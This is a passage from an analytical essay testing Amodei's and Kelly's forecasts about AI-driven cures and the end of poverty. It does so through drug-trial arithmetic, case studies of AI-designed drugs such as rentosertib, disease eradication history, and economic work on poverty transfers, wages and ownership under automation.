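In his list, Amodei concedes most of what Kelly wrote, so they disagree mainly about how fast the benefits would come. Kelly thought the benefits would be slow to appear and that a goal like immortality would take many generations of experiments. Amodei expects most diseases to be overcome within a decade of powerful AI's arrival. He thinks the major discoveries in biology are mostly independent of one another, so researchers could pursue many at once. If each discovery depended on the one before, adding researchers would do little to speed progress.

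### A drug that takes ten years

The time needed to test drugs in patients limits how much a superintelligence could speed up cures by making discoveries faster. Suppose a drug takes three years to discover and seven to test. If a superintelligence made the discovery instantly, the drug would still take seven years, so faster discovery could make the whole process at most 10 ÷ 7 ≈ 1.4 times as fast.

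But most drugs that enter clinical trials fail. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) divides trials into three phases. Phase 1 tests safety and dose in a small number of people, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. According to the FDA's figures, which AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) reproduces, about 70 per cent of drugs pass phase 1, 33 per cent of those pass phase 2, and 25 to 30 per cent of those pass phase 3, so about 6 or 7 per cent pass all three.

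Suppose one candidate in ten succeeds, a team tests candidates one at a time, and every test runs to completion. On average, the team needs ten attempts to find one that succeeds.

| What changes | Years per attempt | Chance of success | Average wait | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 1 in 10 | 100 years | 1 |
| Instant discovery | 7 | 1 in 10 | 70 years | 1.4 times |
| Candidates also fail less often | 7 | 1 in 2 | 14 years | 7 times |
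| Trials also take two years | 2 | 1 in 2 | 4 years | 25 times |

Real failures usually end sooner, so real waits would be shorter, but the pattern would be similar. Choosing better candidates shortens the wait far more than faster discovery, which has little effect by itself. Intelligence might well help with that choice.

Teams can also test candidates at the same time. If ten candidates each have a one-in-ten chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. With thirty it is 96 per cent, and the wait is seven years instead of seventy. This works only if the candidates fail for different reasons. Many experimental Alzheimer's drugs targeted the same protein, beta-amyloid, and one after another failed to help patients. Thirty trials need thirty sets of patients, although researchers can reduce the number of patients by comparing several drugs with a single placebo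 group.

Amodei's best argument about trials is that they are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. Statisticians use a rule of thumb for the number of patients needed in each group:

n ≈ 16 × (s / d)²

The number of patients a trial needs depends on how large the drug's average effect is compared with the typical variation between patients. If the effect is a tenth of that variation, each group needs 1,600 patients for the trial to have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. If the effect is half the variation, 64 are enough. A drug that works twice as well needs only a quarter as many patients, and recruiting them often takes much of the time.

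The rule does not cover safety. If 300 people take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true risk could still be as high as about one in a hundred. To rule out a risk of one in a thousand, researchers need about 3,000 people, however well the drug works. They must also wait for any harm that takes years to appear.

The COVID-19 vaccines are the nearest thing so far to instant discovery. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and American regulators authorised it that December. Testing took eleven months, over a hundred times as long as the design, as Kelly would have expected, but earlier vaccines had usually taken years. Amodei uses the case to argue that good treatments can move through testing quickly, and he thought two months would arguably have been enough. That seems too short, because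 the two doses were four weeks apart. The vaccine also had advantages that most drugs lack. Moderna had been working on the method for years, governments paid for factories before the results were in, and so many people were catching the virus that the trial soon had enough cases to compare. Testing a drug for a disease that worsens over ten years would take much longer.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, a pill from Insilico Medicine for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is among the best tests so far of whether AI can speed up the whole process. In this disease, scar tissue gradually fills the lungs for no known reason. Existing drugs slow it but don't reverse it. One of Insilico's AI systems proposed a protein called TNIK as the target, and another generated a molecule to block it. Ren, Aliper, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical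 and clinical models* that going from the target to a candidate for testing took about 18 months. They also gave the drug to 78 healthy people in a phase 1 trial and found it tolerable. In *AI Meets IPF*, a post about the project, Insilico said it takes 13 months on average to produce a new candidate, compared with two and a half to four years in the rest of the industry.

The phase 2a trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, enrolled 71 patients in China. The investigators randomly assigned them to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking what. The trial mainly tested safety, but the investigators also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports safety results for each group and lung capacity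 results for the highest dose.

| Group | Patients | Patients with serious adverse events | Average change in lung capacity (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | 3 | −20.3 ml (−116.1 to 75.6) |
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 2 | |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 4 | |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 7 | +98.4 ml (10.9 to 185.9) |

The gain at the highest dose is striking because patients with this disease normally lose capacity, but the groups were very small. The difference between 60 mg and placebo is 118.7 ml, and a rough calculation from the two intervals puts the true difference between about −10 ml and 250 ml, so the drug may work very well or not at all. Serious adverse events affected 39 per cent of patients at the highest dose and 18 per cent on placebo. With so few patients this could also be chance, but liver damage was one of the most common reasons for stopping treatment,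 and a larger trial will need to watch for it. The investigators called the results on quality of life "largely inconclusive", though patients on the highest dose reported less trouble with coughing.

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that doctors in Beijing had given rentosertib to the first patient in a larger, phase 3 trial. The company plans to recruit 320 patients, who will come from 47 centres in China, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. Each patient will take rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks, and the main measure is how fast lung capacity declines over the year. The phase 3 trial of nerandomilast, another drug for the same disease, had 1,177 patients, according to MIMS's *Nerandomilast may slow lung function decline in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (2025). Patients on its higher dose lost about 115 ml of lung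 capacity in a year, compared with about 184 ml on placebo. Regulators approved nerandomilast for slowing the decline. If rentosertib really increases lung capacity, it is a much better drug, but impressive results from small trials often shrink in larger ones.

The public registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the trial's main results. The lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the trial's start if all goes well, which would be in about 2030. Insilico announced the candidate in early 2021, after 18 months of discovery, so the whole process would take about ten and a half years. If the AI had found the drug instantly, the process would still have taken about nine years. On this evidence Kelly is right about the present, even though AI did the early work unusually fast.

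### Other AI-designed drugs

No drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill on which the FDA should decide in early 2027. In two phase 3 trials, about 70 per cent of patients who took it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 per cent on placebo. That is a large effect, but AI may deserve only part of the credit, because chemists at Nimbus Therapeutics combined machine learning with physics-based simulations to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and they targeted a protein already known to matter in the disease. Nimbus's head of research has declined to call it the first AI-approved drug. Some other AI candidates have failed, while an antibody for severe asthma that Generate Biomedicines improved with AI is in two phase 3 trials of 786 people each, with results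 due around the end of 2028.

Given the calculation above, the failure rate is the figure to watch. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) counted the AI-discovered molecules that had finished trials by the end of 2023. Between 80 and 90 per cent had passed phase 1, well above the industry's average. In phase 2, where a drug first has to show signs of working, about 40 per cent passed, close to the average for all drugs. The phase 2 figure is based on only a handful of molecules. If it holds, AI has helped researchers design safer molecules but has not yet helped them much in identifying which protein to target, which is what most diseases require.

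Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis founded in 2021 to build on AlphaFold, has found it easier to raise money than to get drugs to patients. Hassabis had promised drugs in trials by the end of 2025. CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* reported that in January 2026 he moved the date to the end of that year. In February the company claimed that its new design system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3, the latest public version, at predicting how unfamiliar proteins and drug molecules fit together. The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* noted that nobody had independently replicated the claim and that the company had not yet tested any of its molecules in people. Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced on 17 November that it had raised another $5 billion, but it still described its results as preclinical. A year's delay is normal for a young drug company, but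 even with a better model of proteins, this one still had to do the usual laboratory and animal tests.

General-purpose AI models are getting better at the early steps too. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reported in August 2026 that between 22 and 35 per cent of the proteins its model designed stuck to their targets, compared with a typical 10 to 15 per cent today. These are the company's own figures, and sticking to a target is only an early step towards a cure. Anthropic also plans to look for drugs against diseases that the industry neglects because the patients are poor. R&D World pointed out that the company had not said who would take promising candidates into trials. Getting a drug into trials may be the hardest part for these diseases, because a trial costs millions of dollars that the drug will never earn back.

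### The disputed enzyme

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic published *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, the first result from its new biology laboratory. If the claim is right, it is a good example of what Amodei has in mind, an AI noticing something in existing data that scientists had missed. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reported that about 950 copies of Claude searched a DNA database for 21 hours, looking for genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They found more than 200,000 and picked 20 for closer study. One copy noticed a string of short, repeating pieces of DNA in viruses that infect bacteria. The string was beside two genes, one for a reverse transcriptase and one for an unknown protein, an arrangement that resembles CRISPR. Human scientists then did the laboratory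 work.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* explained that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and that Anthropic claimed only that Claude seemed to be the first to recognise the wider system around it. Nobody yet knows what the system does. Amodei told the UN Security Council that it might be a new way of editing genes but called the finding "preliminary". Outside scientists had not yet reviewed the paper. A team at Stanford University had independently described a similar system.

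A biologist at the University of Copenhagen then disputed that Claude had made the discovery on its own. He said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the team's work, according to the Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

If Claude drew on those conversations, the case shows only that it can repeat what scientists tell it, and Anthropic would have a serious confidentiality problem. If it did not, the Copenhagen team's work makes the claim more credible in one respect, because human experts had independently reached a matching result. The match can't show whether Claude used the conversations, since anyone who looks carefully at the same viruses should see the same repeats. An independent investigator would have to examine the model's training data and what the copies had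 access to during the search.

Even an undisputed discovery can take decades to become a treatment, as CRISPR shows. The first treatment was approved 36 years after researchers first saw the repeats, and 25 of those years passed before anyone had an editing tool. This favours Amodei, since the slow part was research rather than trials. But biologists did not realise until 2005 that the DNA between the repeats came from viruses, because they first had to sequence enough viruses to find matches. A superintelligence reading the papers of 1990 would have lacked that evidence. It might have made the connection within days of the data becoming available and then saved several more years in developing the editing tool, but the treatment would still have needed trials.

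### Diseases that already have a cure

Tuberculosis suggests that the lack of a cure is not always the main obstacle to reducing deaths from a disease. Doctors have been able to cure it with antibiotics since the middle of the twentieth century. Yet the World Health Organization's *Global tuberculosis report 2025* estimated that 10.7 million people fell ill with it in 2024 and 1.23 million died. Treatment succeeds in 88 per cent of people with the ordinary, drug-sensitive form. But health services diagnosed only 8.3 million of those who fell ill, so more than a fifth were missing from the official count, and many of them got no treatment. Countries and donors spent $5.9 billion on the disease that year, against a target of $22 billion a year by 2027.

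Drugs cure most cases of malaria within days if patients get them in time. The *World malaria report 2025* estimated 282 million cases in 2024 and 610,000 deaths, mostly among young children in Africa. Funding that year was $3.9 billion, less than half of what the World Health Organization's plan called for.

More intelligence could still help. Tuberculosis patients usually take several drugs for six months, and many find it hard to finish. A treatment that worked in a week would save lives even if clinics and budgets stayed the same. But a lack of funding can delay promising treatments and vaccines for years. An experimental tuberculosis vaccine called M72 reduced the disease by about half in a phase 2 trial whose final results came out in 2019. The phase 3 trial did not start until 2024, largely because a vaccine for poor people offered little profit, which made the trial hard to fund.

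Smallpox and polio show how much eradication depends on the disease itself. Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796, but the last natural case occurred in 1977. The final campaign relied heavily on inventions that made vaccination easier. Freeze-dried vaccine survived tropical heat, and a simple forked needle used less vaccine and required little training. Smallpox also caused a visible rash and rarely spread from people without symptoms, so health workers could find each case and vaccinate everyone nearby.

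Polio has had good vaccines since the 1950s, and the campaign to eradicate it began in 1988, when it paralysed about 350,000 people a year. In 2024 there were only 99 recorded cases of the wild virus, all in Afghanistan and Pakistan. The remaining cases are far harder to eliminate, partly because only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, so the virus can spread far before anyone notices it. Children also need several doses, and the weakened virus in the oral vaccine occasionally regains its strength and starts new outbreaks. Scientists have designed a more stable version of the vaccine, and a superintelligence should be good at that kind of design. Where the wild virus remains, though, gunmen have killed vaccinators, and some parents distrust the vaccination teams. A vaccine that needed only one dose would reduce the number of dangerous visits, but vaccinators would still have to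 make some.

### An AI aid for clinicians in Nairobi

Sometimes a clinic lacks knowledge, and AI can already supply some of it. Penda Health, which runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI to test AI Consult, a tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The tool checked the electronic record as a clinician filled it in and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with an explanation when it found a possible mistake. The clinician made the final decision.

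*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Some clinicians, chosen at random, had an AI decision-support tool and the others did not. A panel of 108 doctors reviewed the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer errors in diagnosis and 13 per cent fewer in treatment. The tool prevented about one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14.

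These are large gains from an ordinary model, but fewer errors in the records do not necessarily mean healthier patients. When the clinics followed up, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people who visit such clinics recover anyway, so only a very large study would be likely to detect a benefit. OpenAI's staff helped write the paper, which gives the company an interest in the result.

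The tool made little difference at first. Clinicians ended roughly 35 to 40 per cent of visits with a red warning unresolved, whether or not they had the tool. Among those who had it, the share fell to about 20 per cent after Penda's managers encouraged them to use it and coached those who ignored it. The model's intelligence had not changed, so the improvement came from how people used it. Even then, the tool could help only patients who reached a clinic with the right medicine in stock.

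### What would settle the dispute

Today's drugs can't settle the argument between Kelly and Amodei, because both were writing about machines far more capable than those used to design rentosertib. If rentosertib fails, Amodei can reasonably say that powerful AI had not arrived when Insilico found it. But researchers could decide now what they would count as success.

They would first need to agree on what makes a drug AI-designed, since companies use the label whether AI did one step of the design or all of it. They could then register every such drug before its phase 2 trial, so that no company could leave out its failures, and compare the results with those of other new drugs for the same diseases. About a third of drugs that enter phase 2 now pass it. If the true rate for AI-designed drugs were 60 per cent, about fifty drugs in each group would probably be enough to detect the difference.

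Researchers should also count the years from choosing a target to approving a drug. Amodei assumes in his forecast that this time can fall to about one year, which would allow several attempts at each disease within a decade. If new drugs still needed seven years of trials and failed as often as before after five years of powerful AI, Kelly would have been right. If several now-untreatable diseases had each gone from a new target to an approved cure in two or three years, Amodei would be much closer to the truth. For tuberculosis and malaria, they would need a different test, such as a larger version of the Penda study that followed patients long enough to count recoveries and deaths.

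## Whether greater production would end poverty and hunger

Health services miss many people with tuberculosis even though the drugs are cheap and factories could easily make more. If poverty and hunger also persist for reasons other than limited production, machines could multiply the world's output and still leave many people without enough.

### How many people are poor or hungry

The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less per day than $3 would have bought in the United States in 2021. The Bank's *Poverty* puts their number at 811 million in 2026, about one person in ten, down from around 2.3 billion in 1990. Progress has slowed sharply over the past decade, and the Bank expects more people to be extremely poor in 2030 than today unless income per head grows faster. In *Extreme Poverty*, Mahler (2026) pointed out that over half of the world's poor live in countries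 where poverty is rising, often because of conflict and weak governance.

Five United Nations agencies estimate each year how many people regularly get too little food for a healthy, active life. WHO's *Global hunger levels ease for third consecutive year as regional disparities persist* (2026) gives their latest estimate as 645 million people in 2025, or 7.8 per cent of humanity. Africa has 309 million of them, a fifth of its population. The true total could be between 608 and 696 million, according to Down To Earth's *Global hunger falls in 2025 but world remains off track* (2026), and the central estimate is still 61 million higher than in 2019. The agencies named the war in the Middle East, extreme weather and aid cuts as threats to further progress. The war raises fuel and fertiliser prices, which can cause hunger thousands of miles away.

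Hunger in this sense means a lack of calories. Far more people, 2.69 billion, could not afford a healthy diet in 2025 (Dönmez, 2026, *645M people still faced hunger in 2025 despite 3rd yearly decline*). In 2021 such a diet cost $3.44 a day, also adjusted for local prices. A person living exactly on the World Bank's poverty line could not have bought it even by spending all their money on food.

### Sen and the Bengal famine

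The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization puts the world's food supply at nearly 3,000 kilocalories per person per day, excluding seed and animal feed. The average person needs about 2,350. If each of the 645 million hungry people lacked 300 kilocalories a day, the shortfall would equal about 24 kilocalories a day for each person on Earth, less than 1 per cent of the supply. For decades the world has grown enough calories to end hunger.

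The economist Amartya Sen explained how people can starve in such a world. In 1943, a famine in Bengal, then a province of British India, killed two to three million people. The official inquiry mainly blamed a shortage of rice. But in *Poverty and Famines* (1981), Sen calculated that the supply of food grains in 1943 was only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years, and 13 per cent higher than in 1941, when there was no famine.

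Sen argued that many people had lost their entitlement to food, meaning the food they could obtain through what they owned, earned, traded or were given. Military spending had driven up prices in Bengal, traders and anxious families were hoarding rice, and the authorities ensured that workers in Calcutta's essential industries could buy it cheaply. The wholesale price of rice in Calcutta rose from about 13.5 rupees a maund (37 kilograms) in December 1942 to 37 rupees the following August. Rural wages rose far less. A labourer whose daily wage had bought three kilograms of rice could buy only 1.4 kilograms for his whole family if his wage rose by a quarter while the price rose 2.7-fold. Fishermen and barbers suffered too, because customers who were spending everything on rice stopped buying fish and haircuts. Peasants who grew their own rice were much safer.

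Several scholars think Sen underestimated the shortage. The agricultural economist Peter Bowbrick argued in 1986 that Sen had misread the statistics, and that a government that believed him might share out food when it urgently needed to import more. The official harvest figures were unreliable, since many began as guesses by village officials. The historian Mark Tauger (2003) instead used records from two rice research stations, where a fungal disease had severely damaged many varieties in 1942. If the disease was as bad in ordinary fields, Bengal's rice shortage was far greater than 5 per cent.

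These objections weaken Sen's claim about the harvest but not his explanation of who died. In a severe shortage some people have to go without, and in Bengal they were mostly people whose earnings no longer bought enough rice. The critics show that production can still matter a great deal. More rice in 1943, whether grown in Bengal or imported, would have lowered the price and saved many lives.

Sen acknowledged another limit of his account, which concerns what people can legally obtain. Armed men can take food or block it regardless of the law. In November 2025 the international body that classifies famines confirmed one in El Fasher, a Sudanese city that a paramilitary force had besieged for about eighteen months, and the siege would have kept out food from better harvests elsewhere.

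Cheaper food would also help some people and hurt others. A family that buys 600 kilograms of maize a year at 30 cents a kilogram would save $90 if the price halved. A family that sells 400 kilograms would lose $60. Many small farmers in Africa buy more grain than they sell, so a fall in price would probably help more poor people than it hurt, but anyone who expects machines to make food very cheap should also explain what poor farmers would sell instead. Larger harvests would do little to reduce the costs of storage, processing, transport and shops, which Down To Earth reported together often keep nutritious foods expensive. Robots might reduce those costs too, if someone built the roads and cold stores.

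### What it would cost to end extreme poverty

If people are hungry because they lack money, the obvious remedy is to give them some. The "poverty gap", the total amount by which extremely poor people fall short of the extreme poverty line, is only about 0.08 per cent of world output. Closing this gap exactly would require knowing how much each family lacks, which nobody does. Household surveys typically reach between one person in 10,000 and one in 100,000, and families would have a reason to understate their spending if their payments depended on it.

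Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues (2025), in *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, estimated the cost under these conditions. They revised the estimate in September 2026, with surveys from 34 countries that are home to 76 per cent of the world's extremely poor people. The method has four steps:

1. The surveys record what each household consumes, along with things an official could check, such as what its house is made of.
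2. A computer program learns from 60 per cent of the households how much a family with given characteristics is likely to lack.
3. The program sets a payment for each household so that a given budget closes as much of the poverty gap as possible.
4. The researchers test the payments on the other 40 per cent of households and raise the budget until only 1 per cent of people in each country remain below the line.

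*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) estimates the cost for the 34 countries at $211 billion a year. With perfect information it would be $52 billion, because no money would go to people who did not need it. Giving everyone in those countries an income equal to the poverty line would cost about $1.1 trillion. Extrapolating to the rest of the world, the paper estimates that reducing extreme poverty to 1 per cent would cost $304 billion a year, which is 0.28 per cent of world output and about an eighth of what people spend on alcohol.

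The estimate has been fairly stable. In October 2025, Sahoo and colleagues put it at $335 billion, using surveys from only 19 countries. Later that year, with 23 countries, their worldwide figure was roughly $318 billion, according to Stanford GSB. All three estimates are about 0.3 per cent of world output.

The main result uses the World Bank's old poverty line of $2.15 a day at 2017 prices. With the current line of $3, the cost for the 34 countries rises by 64 per cent, to $347 billion. If the worldwide cost rose by the same proportion, it would be about $500 billion a year, just under half a per cent of world output.

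The researchers estimated how much money would have to be transferred, which is only part of the difficulty. The payments would have to continue every year, on top of existing help, and would average 16 per cent of national output in the countries studied, compared with 7 per cent for foreign aid in 2023. So much foreign money could raise the value of a country's currency and make its exports harder to sell. Administration would probably cost far less than the payments. There is some evidence that the payments would do more good than the calculation assumes. In a large experiment in rural Kenya, local economies grew by about $2.50 for every dollar villagers received.

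A superintelligence could help by working out who is poor. In Togo, Sahoo and colleagues found that payments based only on satellite images would cost 24 per cent less than giving everyone the same amount, but 18 per cent more than payments based on household surveys. At best, machines could reduce the cost from $211 billion to the $52 billion possible with perfect information. Somebody would still have to provide that money. A government would also need to know every family's spending in detail to get the cost that low, and many families might reasonably refuse to reveal it.

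The sum is small enough that a lack of world output can't be why extreme poverty persists. Yet in 2023 the rich countries of the OECD gave aid for all purposes equal to 0.21 per cent of world output, and they have since cut it deeply.

### Growth and generosity

Optimists can accept all this and still argue for greater production, because most people who escaped poverty in the past did not do so through redistribution. In *Extreme poverty*, the World Bank estimates that about 60 per cent of people were extremely poor in 1950 and credits much of the decline since then to economic growth. China and India reduced poverty without relying on redistribution from rich countries. In *Growth is Good for the Poor* (2002), David Dollar and Aart Kraay compared 92 countries over four decades and found that the incomes of the poorest fifth rose on average in line with everyone else's.

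If that pattern continued, very fast growth would end most extreme poverty quickly. Someone living on $1.50 a day needs to double their income to reach $3. Doubling takes 35 years if their income grows by 2 per cent a year, and less than four years if it grows by 20 per cent, as in Amodei's "dream scenario".

Growth also makes aid easier to afford. If world output tripled and rich countries went on giving 0.21 per cent of it, their aid would equal 0.63 per cent of today's output. That would be more than enough to pay for the transfers, even at the $3 line, provided donors sent all of the money to poor families as cash. This argument is strong because it requires rich countries only to keep giving the same share. Their record is mixed. In 1970 the UN called on them to give 0.7 per cent of their national income, but as a group they have never done so, though their income per head has more than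 doubled since.

Growth reduced poverty in East Asia largely because farmers earned more from their land and their children found jobs in factories. With superintelligence, an economy could grow just as fast by building machines to do the work of both, so the argument from past growth may not apply. The World Bank calls growth necessary but not enough, and regards jobs as the main way out of poverty.

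### Wages when machines can do the work

Machines have usually raised wages. A driver with a lorry moves far more than a porter with a basket, and employers compete for drivers. Wages could fall, however, if machines could do the whole job:

1. An employer will not pay a worker more than the work is worth to the business.
2. If a machine can do the same work equally well, the employer will not pay a worker more than the machine costs either.
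3. As machines get cheaper, the most a worker can earn in that job falls.
4. Workers who leave for other jobs push down wages there, unless demand for those jobs grows quickly enough.
5. If machines can do every job, there is nowhere left to go where people have an advantage.

A lower wage in dollars does not necessarily make a worker poorer, because goods become cheaper too. Suppose a robot costs $2 an hour to run and a day's food costs $3. A worker whose wage matches the robot's running cost must work an hour and a half to buy that food. If both prices fall by 90%, the worker still needs an hour and a half. But if the robot's cost falls to 20 cents an hour and food only halves in price, because land and water are still scarce, the worker must work seven and a half hours to buy a day's food.

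Economists disagree about which case is more likely. In *Robot Arithmetic*, Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning (2019) showed that under fairly general assumptions new machines raise the average wage, provided machines become cheaper relative to the goods people consume. But they assumed that the economy can produce more of every input except labour. That is not true of land, which is the input that matters most to someone who spends most of their income on food. The usual warning is that human labour could lose its value as horses' labour did. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1920 but roughly 3 million in 1960, because tractors had made a horse's work worth less than its feed. Unlike horses, people can own the machines and could earn income from them even if wages fell.

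### Who would own the machines

If wages became a tiny part of the economy, people's incomes would depend mostly on what they owned or what others gave them. Thomas Piketty had claimed that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich can reinvest much of what their property earns. His critics replied that machines need workers, so building more machines makes each one less profitable and raises wages. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel agreed with the critics about the past, but argued that this would no longer limit inequality once machines could replace workers entirely. They thought those who owned the most at that point, or their heirs, could end up owning almost everything. Trammell and Patel concluded that only a steeply progressive tax on capital would stop this, and that countries would have to coordinate it because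 capital can move across borders.

But extreme inequality is not the same as poverty. The World Inequality Lab estimates that the poorer half of humanity receives about 8 per cent of the world's income and owns about 2 per cent of its wealth. If all income came from wealth and nobody shared any of it, the poorer half's share of income would fall from 8 per cent to 2. World output would then have to quadruple to restore their current income. If output rose tenfold, their income would be two and a half times what it is now, while the richer half's would be almost eleven times what it is now.

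That average does not describe the people superintelligence is meant to help, since the poorest of the poorer half own very little or are in debt. Some own land, and falling wages elsewhere would not starve a family that lives mainly on its own crops, but a landless labourer in Bihar has no such protection. Sharma's Cognitive Kardashev Scale has a similar gap, since dividing the world's computing power by its population does not show who has access to it.

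Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz's *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021) examines how artificial intelligence could affect poor countries. Countries such as South Korea and China grew rich partly by selling goods made with cheap labour. If machines in Ohio can sew shirts for less than workers in Dhaka, Bangladesh can no longer follow that path. Korinek and Stiglitz also warn that a government can compensate the people who lose from automation only if it can tax those who gain. If the gains go to companies abroad, another country collects the tax, and Bangladesh doesn't have that revenue to compensate its workers.

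In *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), the World Bank estimates that generative AI puts 4.5 per cent of jobs at risk of automation in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2 per cent in high-income countries. It could make workers meaningfully more productive in 16.2 per cent of jobs in developing countries, nearly the same share as in rich ones. The Bank thinks AI could help developing countries achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if governments quickly improve electricity, internet access, skills and institutions. These encouraging figures are for generative AI, so they are weak evidence about the machines singularitarians expect. Jobs in poor countries are safer now partly because more of them involve physical work, and a cheap, capable robot would remove that protection.

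### Weak links

Wealth produced by machines might also arrive much more slowly than the people predicting it expect. The economist Charles Jones describes production as a chain limited by its weakest links, and Amodei made much the same point about medical research.

In a simple version, machines take over a share *s* of the work that goes into the economy's output and do it instantly and for nothing. The rest takes as long as before, and nobody can skip it. Output then rises by a factor of

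1 / (1 − s)

If machines did a third of the work, output would rise by half. It would double at 50 per cent, increase tenfold at 90 per cent and a hundredfold at 99 per cent. Most of the gain comes when almost no work is left for people. Real economies are more flexible, because people can move from the automated work to the rest and buyers can switch to whatever has become cheap. This flexibility has limits, since a family can't replace food with software.

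Jones and Christopher Tonetti quantify this in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, using American data on how automation has affected growth. In their model, growth speeds up over the next 75 years, but so gradually that output is only about 4 per cent higher in 2040 than it would otherwise be, and about 19 per cent higher in 2060. The estimate assumes that automation continues roughly as it has in the past. A superintelligence that could do every job within a few years would break that pattern, so the model can't predict whether such a machine is coming. It does show that automating a great deal of work would not be enough to cause an explosion in output.

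Weak links also affect wages. As long as people do the work that holds everything else back, that work is valuable and they can earn well. A nurse's wage, for example, can rise because software has become cheap. It is therefore hard to believe both that human bottlenecks will keep growth slow and that automation will soon make human work worthless. Optimists face a similar problem, because by the time output could grow a hundredfold, most people would have little to sell. If the last bottleneck is land or energy instead of labour, its owners will collect the gains.

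In poor countries, a lack of basic services often limits what advanced technology can do. According to the World Bank, nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa have no reliable electricity, and more than two-thirds have no dependable internet connection. Even a very capable AI tutor is of little use in these schools.

### Universal high income

Musk promises everyone a high income but has not explained how to pay for it. Giving $12,000 a year, well below what most Americans would call high, to each of the world's 8.2 billion people would cost $98 trillion, about nine-tenths of what the world now produces in a year. Ending extreme poverty would take a fraction of 1 per cent of world output, but a high income for all would require far greater production, so Musk's emphasis on robots makes sense for that goal.

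Altman offered a more definite plan, an American Equity Fund, in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). Each year, large companies would contribute shares worth 2.5 per cent of their market value, landowners would pay 2.5 per cent of their land's value in cash, and every adult citizen would receive an equal part. He estimated that within a decade each of the country's 250 million adults could get about $13,500 a year. This answers the problem Trammell and Patel raised, because people would own part of the machines instead of relying on wages. Alaska has done something similar on a small scale since 1982, paying residents a yearly dividend from its oil money.

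But Altman's fund is for Americans. Malawi could copy it, but the fund would have little to distribute, because the country has few large companies to tax and its whole output is only several hundred dollars a person. Altman has also suggested giving everyone in the world a share of computing power, which they could use, sell or pool. A villager without electricity could sell her share, but if computing power became as abundant as Altman hopes, she would get very little for it.

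*The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away a growing share of any very large profits, for example those above 1 per cent of world output, to benefit the whole world. The promise costs a company almost nothing today because it will probably never have to pay. If one company earned 2 per cent of world output and gave away a fifth of everything above 1 per cent, it would give 0.2 per cent of world output, about 70 per cent of what Sahoo and colleagues estimate it would take to end extreme poverty. The plan's weakness is enforcement, since a company that rich might be more powerful than the courts meant to hold it to its promise.

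Voters might be more willing to pay for aid than governments assume. In a survey of 18 countries in early 2026, which Sahoo and colleagues reproduce, 73.5 per cent of people in the nine OECD countries supported giving 0.5 per cent of national output in aid to poor countries. However, supporting aid in a survey does not commit anyone to paying for it, and several of those countries were cutting aid at the time.

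### Trials with farmers and small businesses

Ordinary AI has already reached some poor households, and a few trials show how much information alone can help them. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted monsoon forecasts to about 38 million farmers. A farmer who plants after the first shower can lose the seed if a dry spell follows, while one who waits too long loses part of the growing season. The forecasts combined AI weather models from Google and the European weather centre with historical rainfall records, and predicted the start of steady rain up to four weeks ahead. That year the monsoon came early and then stalled for about three weeks, a pause the forecasts had predicted. In later telephone surveys, roughly a third to a half of the farmers surveyed said they had changed what they planted or when they planted it.

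There was no comparison group, so nobody knows how much more those farmers earned. The best evidence that such forecasts are useful comes from an earlier randomised trial by Fiona Burlig and colleagues in 250 villages in the Indian state of Telangana. That trial used a forecast made without these AI models. Farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they expected planted less land, and those who got good news spent more on their crops. People with land could act on the forecast, but the labourers they hire would benefit only if better planting led to more work or higher pay.

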